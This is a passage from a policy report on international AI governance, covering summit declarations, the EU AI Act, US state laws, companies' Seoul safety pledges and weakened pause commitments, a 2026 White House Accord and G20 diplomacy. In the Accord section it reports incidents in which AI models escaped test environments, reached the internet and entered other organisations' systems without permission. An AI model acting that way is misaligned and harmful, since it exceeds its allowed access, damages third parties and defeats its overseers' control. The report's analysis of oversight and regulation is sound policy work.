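Binding rules have mostly developed separately from the summit declarations. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. No summit text grants powers comparable to those the Act gives the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself and require changes if it finds a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

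Even so, some of the Act's wording comes from the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, a month after the summit. According to Recital 110, part of the introductory text that explains the law, "international approaches" have drawn attention to several dangers, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Diplomats had put this exact phrase in the Declaration in place of a blunter one, softening the draft until 28 countries could accept it. A recital creates no duties of its own, but it helps officials and courts interpret the duties in the articles, in this case the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

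The connection to American state laws is less direct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. California's legislature noted that leading developers already published such plans voluntarily. Many of those companies had pledged to do so in Seoul, so the summit may have helped create the practice that California then made compulsory. More generally, Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn company practices into legal requirements.

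Neither route involves the US federal government or the Chinese government. The EU and two American states have gone further than the US federal government towards binding rules similar to the summit texts. The federal government endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under Biden but has since opposed most such regulation.

### Did governments lose interest in severe risk?

After the Paris summit, many supporters of the Bletchley process thought it had lost its purpose. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting had exposed "deep fractures" and that the series might no longer play the role its founders intended. JD Vance had told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In the following year, the American institute and the international network both removed "safety"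 from their names. The failure to deliver thresholds is stronger evidence of lost purpose than the name changes, because governments had said they would deliver them.

An institute, however, has employees, agreements with companies and a reason to defend its own existence, unlike a declaration, which has no staff and so loses influence when ministers change. The American institute has lasted through a change of president, two new names and several changes of director, while the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five. Some of the companies it tests now back it, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

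Both accounts fit the evidence if the summits and the institutes are considered separately. Severe risk largely disappeared from governments' joint statements after Seoul, but their specialists kept working on it. It came to mean mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, at least in Washington, and officials treated it as a national security matter. RUSI had recommended something like this after Paris, arguing that a narrower focus on security risks might prove more practical.

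The change makes cooperation with China harder, because security agencies rarely publish their findings and are less likely than a civilian scientific body to share them with a rival. Despite its record, the American centre would also be relatively easy to close, because Congress has never given it permanent legal standing.

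## What companies did with the safety pledges they made

AI companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 than governments did. They agreed to decide which severe risks they would not accept, publish those limits before the Paris summit, and hold back any model they could not keep within them. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published their limits, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Four leading Western developers have since weakened their promises to hold back models that exceed their limits.

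### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made the pledge on the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models that American officials tested in 2026.

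Two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, and two American companies, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company promised to assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how safeguards would keep its models below them. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering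 all this before the Paris summit.

The companies used the verbs "will" and "commit" for these steps, firmer language than the ministers in Seoul used the next day. The companies also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

But each company sets its own thresholds, takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and can withhold commercially sensitive details. Companies' approaches "may evolve" as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. This clause covers all eight paragraphs of the pledge, including the promise not to develop or deploy. A company can therefore argue that rewriting its strictest promise doesn't break the pledge.

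### Who met the Paris deadline

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. The table combines the March 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with the version online in December 2025.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework public by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in March 2025, final version by December | xAI |
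| Nothing in March 2025, framework by December | Nvidia |
| Related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, made a stricter count when it graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. Six had fully met the pledge, four had partly met it and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten that did not fully meet the pledge, although both had published something. The Midas Project found vague thresholds at every company.

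### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. The Seoul promise covers both, but only six frameworks do: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has neither.

A framework with a halting condition may still rarely require a company to halt. Meta, for example, based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a plain reading, a dangerous model might stay below the threshold if attackers could get the same help from a rival's product.

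*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher without new science.

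All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

The benchmark is demanding for a young industry that has no equivalent of aviation's long record of accidents. The study also grades companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Outsiders have few ways to check conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had committed to outside reviews of their compliance.

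The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, existing harms and protection for whistleblowers. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous December, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

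| Company | Seoul pledge | Framework published | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
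| xAI | Signed | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Seven of the eight companies assessed in both editions scored lower in the second. The drop may partly reflect changes to the assessment rather than worse behaviour, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. The institute also campaigns on AI safety, and its chair, Max Tegmark, described AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

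The three assessments used different methods, but all ranked Anthropic first and faulted companies for setting thresholds that are too vague. The second finding matters more for the Seoul pledge, because no one can show that a company has crossed a threshold it has not clearly defined.

### Chinese developers and their own pledge

Only one Chinese company signed at first, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions against reading this as a lack of interest. Before the summit, the pledge's creators realised that an agreement without Chinese developers would be of limited use, and approached several of them.

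Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of domestic AI Safety Commitments by early 2025. They did so through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. METR's list of resources describes these commitments as mirroring the Seoul ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek took part but was missing from a second round.

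Outsiders have even less evidence on how Chinese companies have carried out these promises. In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute that works with the alliance, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine of them as medium risk and three as low risk. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has kept most of its reported safety results anonymous, so readers usually cannot connect a finding with a company's promise.

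According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers generally treat safety as a state requirement rather than a research priority of their own. Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and political content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so a company can follow the government's rules closely and still have no plan for the dangers the Seoul pledge covers. Several people the Asia Society spoke to also blamed American chip controls for leaving Chinese developers less computing power for safety tests.

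Lack of expertise is a weaker excuse. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign in Seoul, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, developed with Concordia AI, and results from its own evaluations.

### Z.ai's missing framework

Failing to publish anything is the clearest breach of the pledge, because outsiders can detect it without interpreting a threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published anything as of late 2025. Neither had five of the 17 other signatories, if IBM's and Samsung's documents do not count. Z.ai is the most important Chinese case because it signed first and now makes some of the strongest open-weight models.

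In May 2024 Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, welcomed the pledge and spoke of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". His company agreed to publish its framework by 10 February 2025. METR found no framework in March or December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. By then Z.ai had released several more models.

Z.ai does not appear to have explained the omission publicly, though it answered the institute's survey, which xAI and Mistral did not. The institute said Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, and called this "complete passivity". That approach might satisfy Chinese regulators, but it does not meet the pledge, in which Z.ai promised to set and explain thresholds itself.

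Zhang also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. He was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign it. His signature suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but no one could tell from it what his company would do about its next model.

The pledge contains no penalty, and the main consequence for Z.ai, which has not published a safety framework, was a grade of D− in that category. The reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing relevant commitments. When American officials reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had never refused to help build a working cyberattack, outsiders had no published threshold to compare the result with. The same would be true of a new model from Mistral, which also has no published framework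 and scored lower than Z.ai.

### The promise to stop

In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still set conditions for halting both the release and the development of a model. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the company's unilateral commitment to pause with a weaker commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing.

The case for such a condition follows the logic of the assurance game. A careful developer that stops alone loses its lead to less careful ones, which may leave the world no safer. It also loses the revenue and the advanced models it needs for safety research.

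Other companies besides Anthropic weakened their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. They argued that if every company uses the others' behaviour to excuse its own, standards will fall at all of them. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because others had treated its policy as a model.

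Whether the change broke the Seoul pledge is debatable. The promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition, so a company that went ahead because its rivals had would break the promise as written. But the clause on evolving approaches gives a company that publishes its reasons a reasonable defence. No outside body has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

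In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals did would have been stronger evidence of intent, because a company that did not mean it would have risked either its business or an obvious breach. The conditional pledges carry much less risk. They also do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Chinese developers that have published no thresholds make the condition harder to meet, because their rivals cannot tell what standard they would apply.

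### When the pledges became law

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the Seoul pledge into legal duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it | Supply it to the EU's AI Office |
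| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

METR quotes SB 53 as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, though the developer may still choose its own thresholds. The law punishes companies for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A provision that the company "may consider" a pause, for example, is almost impossible to violate. Illinois has gone further in one respect by passing a law that requires independent audits.

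The EU code is stricter about wording and requires companies that follow it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can instead show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Because Mistral signed, it may have given European officials a framework that it has never shown the public.

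These laws have visibly changed companies' safety documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document that describes how it would identify a serious incident, assemble a response team and notify the authorities on time. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. The Californian law now requires OpenAI to do so for incidents the law covers, regardless of the company's own policy.

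Penalties have not yet made the central promise stronger. The updated frameworks often still lack measurable thresholds and independent audits, and the leading companies weakened their pause commitments during the same period. Fining companies for breaking their own rules may even encourage them to write looser ones, much as governments prefer promises they expect to keep. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment the month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing does not show that the law was the reason. Before any fines were possible, Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring their risks against those of competitors. European regulators have had their powers for only four months and New York's law has not taken effect, so it is too early to know how companies will behave when a regulator challenges them.

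### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six had also made the Seoul pledge.

Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

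- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

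The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, and recent incidents had given them reason to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

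The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

The Accord is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul pledge, which only required companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in their assessments. It also addresses weaknesses in how companies oversee safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without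 senior executives' approval. Giving the auditor's findings to a board committee would make it harder to hide such decisions from directors.

The Accord does less to address the danger of the models themselves. None of its four layers involves setting a threshold, publishing a framework or withholding a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Auditors will check whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, at least until the minimum standards arrive. An auditor could therefore approve controls that work as designed even if another company would consider the model too dangerous to release.

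The Accord also has no Chinese signatories, whereas three Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, eventually signed the Seoul pledge. None of them published its framework, but all three accepted the same written standard as their American competitors, and anyone can still hold them to it.

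## What it means when national leaders stay away

No American or Chinese president has attended any of the four AI summits. The rank of the people the two countries sent has had almost no connection with whether they endorsed the result, although commentators have often taken a president's absence as a sign that a summit will achieve little. A president's presence would probably matter more for a demanding agreement than for the texts governments have negotiated so far.

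### Who came to the AI summits

Eleven days before the Bletchley summit, Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader who had agreed to join Rishi Sunak. Meloni attended. Justin Trudeau of Canada and Fumio Kishida of Japan took part remotely. Kishida joined from his office in Tokyo, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Emmanuel Macron of France and Olaf Scholz of Germany did not travel to Bletchley. Joe Biden sent his vice president, Kamala Harris. *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (Landi, 2023) reported that she would attend only one of the two days.

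The absent G7 leaders seem to have given little public explanation. The clearest reason came from outside the group, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had planned to attend until the war with Hamas began. Downing Street denied that anyone had snubbed Sunak. It pointed instead to Harris, to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, according to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*

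The table shows the most senior representative that each power sent to each summit, and whether it endorsed the main texts.

| Summit | United States | Endorsed | China | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Kamala Harris, vice president | Yes | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Kamala Harris, by video | Yes | Delegation to the ministers' meeting; name and rank unclear | No |
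| Paris, 2025 | JD Vance, vice president | No | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Yes | No senior figure reported | Yes |

The United States sent its vice president to Paris but refused to endorse the statement. A year later it sent an adviser to New Delhi and endorsed the declaration. China sent a much more senior official to Paris than to Bletchley. Zhang, a vice premier, helps run the whole government and sits on the Communist Party's Politburo. China endorsed the texts from both summits, and later endorsed the New Delhi declaration although it barely took part in that summit.

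### What a leader adds

Leaders are most useful when an agreement requires trading concessions on subjects handled by different ministries. The political scientist Robert Putnam describes such a trade in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam concluded that each government adopted a policy it would not have pursued without the negotiation, but that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy the other governments were demanding.

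A comparable bargain on AI might exchange looser American chip controls for outside tests of Chinese models. Nobody proposed such a bargain, but a vice minister of science could hardly have agreed to it at Bletchley anyway, and Harris could not have offered it without Biden's approval.

Ordinary disputes about wording rarely need a president. Officials hoped to settle the Bletchley text a week before the summit, and a deputy who has clear instructions and can phone their government can resolve any remaining phrase. The G20, a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, works similarly. Its leaders' personal representatives, or sherpas, draft the declaration over several months. They have scheduled their final talks for 11 and 12 December 2026, just before the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, according to *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*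 (Oskolkova, 2026). The leaders should have little to negotiate unless the sherpas fail to agree.

A summit also gives ministries a deadline, as the nuclear security summits did. Officials have a stronger reason to finish an announcement in time if a leader is coming, though a vice president was enough at Bletchley, where Harris brought plans for an American AI safety institute. Senior attendance doesn't guarantee results. Vance, Zhang and many national leaders went to Paris, but they had no agreed proposals on severe-risk thresholds to discuss.

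A long journey can show that a leader takes a subject seriously, because a president has little time to spare. But it is evidence of concern about AI safety only if a leader who did not care would have stayed at home, and leaders have plenty of other reasons to travel. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021), by the political scientists Matt Malis and Alastair Smith, found that leaders who met the American president were less likely to lose office afterwards, so such a meeting may be a personal benefit rather than a sacrifice. Leaders may also travel for business. Perrigo described the New Delhi summit as a trade fair as much as a diplomatic meeting, and many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms there. If a leader attends to win investment, others learn very little about how the leader's own government would treat a dangerous model.

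Leaders who announce a promise themselves may find it harder to disown later. Ministers can speak for their governments, but voters and rivals are less likely to remember what they said. The Seoul leaders made this kind of personal commitment in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which begins "We, world leaders". But a leader's personal commitment ends when they lose power. Within a year of the meeting, six of the ten countries behind the declaration had changed leaders: Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

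Private conversation between leaders is the hardest thing for a deputy to replace. An envoy can deliver a sensitive message, but leaders tend to trust their own impressions of a rival. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged hostile states in the 1930s and the Cold War, and found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions while the agencies paid more attention to military strength.

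Marcus Holmes argued in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that these impressions can be valuable because people convey their intentions through expressions and tone of voice, which letters and envoys cannot reproduce. One of his main cases was Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Part of his explanation relies on research into how the brain mirrors other people's actions, which some neuroscientists dispute.

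Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came away from his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. German troops occupied Prague six months later. The assurance game requires each president to be confident that the other will restrain AI development. A meeting could increase that confidence without making it more accurate, so it would be a poor substitute for inspecting data centres.

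Leaders who take part by video keep some of their public role but very little of their private one, because they cannot take each other aside afterwards. The Seoul leaders' session lasted 102 minutes, going by the times Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD took part. An equal split would have given each eight and a half minutes, with no time left for the AI companies present. Kishida delivered a video message, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, and Meloni did the same, according to the Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

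### Did empty chairs make Bletchley less credible?

Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg before the Bletchley summit that "it does matter who turns up". He was talking mainly about British influence, and thought the United States and the European Union would settle the important questions between themselves because Britain's market was too small for it to lead. Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* how difficult it had been to win support from world leaders.

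Opinion improved after the summit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* pointed to concrete announcements that had not been guaranteed. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, called the summit a very good idea and, overall, very well executed. Both assessments came from Britain, where a summit attended by the American vice president and China probably seemed a bigger success than it did elsewhere.

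The summits' results are better evidence than their reviews of whether it matters that leaders stay away. Neither Biden nor Xi Jinping attended the Bletchley summit, but the United States and China both endorsed the Declaration, and governments later kept its main promises. The Paris and New Delhi summits attracted far more people and many more countries but produced weaker language on severe risks.

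Observers also read too much into absences from Seoul. Before the summit, Fast Company Middle East reported that Canada and the Netherlands would not send representatives, and that experts thought the wider movement towards a global agreement on AI was faltering. Canada did attend the ministers' meeting, and both countries endorsed the ministers' statement. CSIS accepted that attendance and press coverage were down from Bletchley, but said this was to be expected at an event billed as a "mini summit". The leaders who met by video still agreed to form the network of safety institutes.

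The Seoul summit also allows a rough comparison between the promises of leaders and ministers. Leaders delivered the network but no visible system for monitoring incidents, and ministers delivered testing guidelines but no thresholds. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to have mattered more than the seniority of whoever accepted it.

These summits can't show whether presidents are needed, because there have been only four and no American or Chinese president attended any of them. The changes of host, guest list and American president also explain the weaker language better than the larger number of leaders does.

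Weak language could also be a cause of high attendance rather than a result of it, since leaders may prefer summits where the text is harmless and success is almost certain. Leaders' absence may even make a first agreement easier. Beijing risked less by letting a vice minister endorse an unfamiliar text than it would have by attaching Xi's prestige to it. Whether this influenced Beijing's choice is uncertain, since the Chinese government has not explained how it chose its delegation.

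### An absent leader is different from an absent country

Whether a government endorses a declaration is a much better guide to its position than whether its leader attends. Governments have combined attendance and endorsement in several ways.

| Situation | Example | Did the government endorse the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is absent but a deputy attends | United States at Bletchley | Yes |
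| The country barely takes part | China in New Delhi | Yes |
| The country attends but does not endorse | United States in Paris | No |
| The country boycotts the meeting | United States at the G20 in Johannesburg | No |
| The host excludes the country | South Africa at the G20 in Miami | It has no opportunity to |

Attendance and endorsement were only loosely connected at the Seoul ministers' meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 19 governments as main participants, and China was the only one that did not adopt the statement. Nine other countries adopted it without appearing on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The ministry listed only the main participants, so some of the nine may have sent junior officials or joined by video. But a government evidently did not need to send a prominent delegation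 to adopt the statement.

A government usually shows its opposition to a text most strongly by attending the meeting and refusing to endorse it. American officials in Paris had the statement in front of them, knew that dozens of governments would endorse it and still declined. It is unclear whether China refused in Seoul, because the hosts may not have asked it to endorse. A boycott is more ambiguous, since a government may be objecting to the host, the other guests or the agenda. Russia's absence from the 2016 nuclear security summit, for instance, had as much to do with Ukraine as with nuclear issues.

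These differences affect what the remaining governments can do. If only the leader is missing, they can negotiate with the deputy as usual. If a country refuses the text, they can ask what it objects to and try again. India in effect did this when it offered the United States a declaration without the terms American officials had disliked in Paris. If a country sends no delegation, the other governments have nobody there to ask about its objections.

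### The American boycott of Johannesburg

The G20 is a useful comparison because the United States boycotted its summit and then took over as host. In November 2025 South Africa held the group's first summit in Africa, and every member except the United States attended. Only 67% of the members sent a head of state or government, the lowest share in the group's history, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. Xi sent his premier, Li Qiang. Vladimir Putin sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of his administration, to lead the Russian delegation, according to Sega's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*.

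The G20 decides by consensus, and the United States had told South Africa that it opposed any text presented as a consensus position without American agreement. The leaders and deputies in Johannesburg adopted a declaration anyway, and did so on the first day rather than at the end, when declarations are usually adopted. Argentina attended but did not endorse it. The US boycott probably even made some of the drafting easier, because no American was in the room to object to the passages on climate change.

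The United States and South Africa also quarrelled over the rank of the American who would accept the G20 presidency. The White House wanted a diplomat from its embassy to accept it on Trump's behalf at the end of the summit, but South Africa refused to let President Cyril Ramaphosa hand over to so junior an official. Hosts care about the rank of their guests, even though a deputy can read out a position as well as a president can. The argument contributed to a much more serious dispute.

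South Africa's victory was also short-lived. The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and dropped most of South Africa's agenda, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them for ministers. The United States has scheduled five ministerial meetings, and the three themes of its presidency are deregulation, energy supply and AI.

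Other governments could write a declaration on frontier AI without the United States, as they largely did in Paris, but they would find it much harder to make it work. A group of countries can carry out many promises on debt or development without American help. If the United States stayed out of rules for the most capable models, however, those rules would not cover most of the companies that build them. Its absence can therefore do more damage to an AI agreement than it did to the Johannesburg text.

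### South Africa's exclusion from Miami

South Africa will not attend the G20 summit in Miami because Trump did not invite it. He announced the decision in November 2025, accusing the South African government of mistreating white Afrikaners, which it denies, and of failing to hand over the G20 presidency properly. Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also complained that the Johannesburg summit had pursued "radical agendas" over American objections. The Miami summit's website lists Poland, which is not a G20 member, among the participants and leaves out South Africa.

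Being excluded is worse for a country than sending a deputy or staying away by choice. South Africa can neither influence the text nor refuse it, and it has lost its part in the usual arrangement in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* warned that dropping this arrangement could make the G20 more dependent on the host's preferences.

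The exclusion has had few consequences for Washington so far. South Africa chose to sit out the year and did not ask other members to boycott the summit. Its presidential spokesman said it would be "unhelpful" if the year went to waste and the group collapsed, according to Vanguard's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025). The chair of the African Union's commission condemned the decision, and in October 2026 Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called on the United States to invite South Africa. South Africa's ambassador in Washington replied that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the host in 2027, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

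Hosts of AI summits have even more freedom, because the series has no permanent members. Britain left China out of the testing session at Bletchley, and South Korea left it out of the leaders' session in Seoul. Neither host broke a rule or had to justify itself to the rest of the group. A G20 member that is left out can at least point to its membership, as Ramaphosa did for South Africa.

A smaller guest list has not produced agreement on everything either. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, ministers agreed by consensus on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, along with initiatives on adopting AI and training workers. But China objected to several paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement that month, and trade ministers could not agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. The ministers Rubio hosted in Atlanta at the end of October finished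 without a joint communiqué, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026). They also did not pose for the usual group photograph, because European officials refused to stand next to Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. The Lowy Institute concluded that having fewer priorities does not remove the underlying conflicts.

Lavrov will represent Russia in Miami as well, since Putin is not going. The official reason is Putin's busy schedule, Sega reports. Xi is expected to attend. The State Department announced his visit on 12 November, and Trump repeated on 5 December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trump and Xi would then both be at a summit with AI among its themes, which no host of an AI summit has achieved. Their attendance may still reveal little about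 the declaration. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) quotes a delegation member who said in the summer that the Americans were treating the event as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". If the leaders adopt a text, South Africa will be the only member that had no chance to endorse it or refuse.

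## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI-related events. They have not issued a joint statement on AI from any of these meetings. Each government publishes its own readout, or summary, and comparing the two is often the best way for outsiders to judge what was agreed.

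### Geneva and Lima: the talks under Biden

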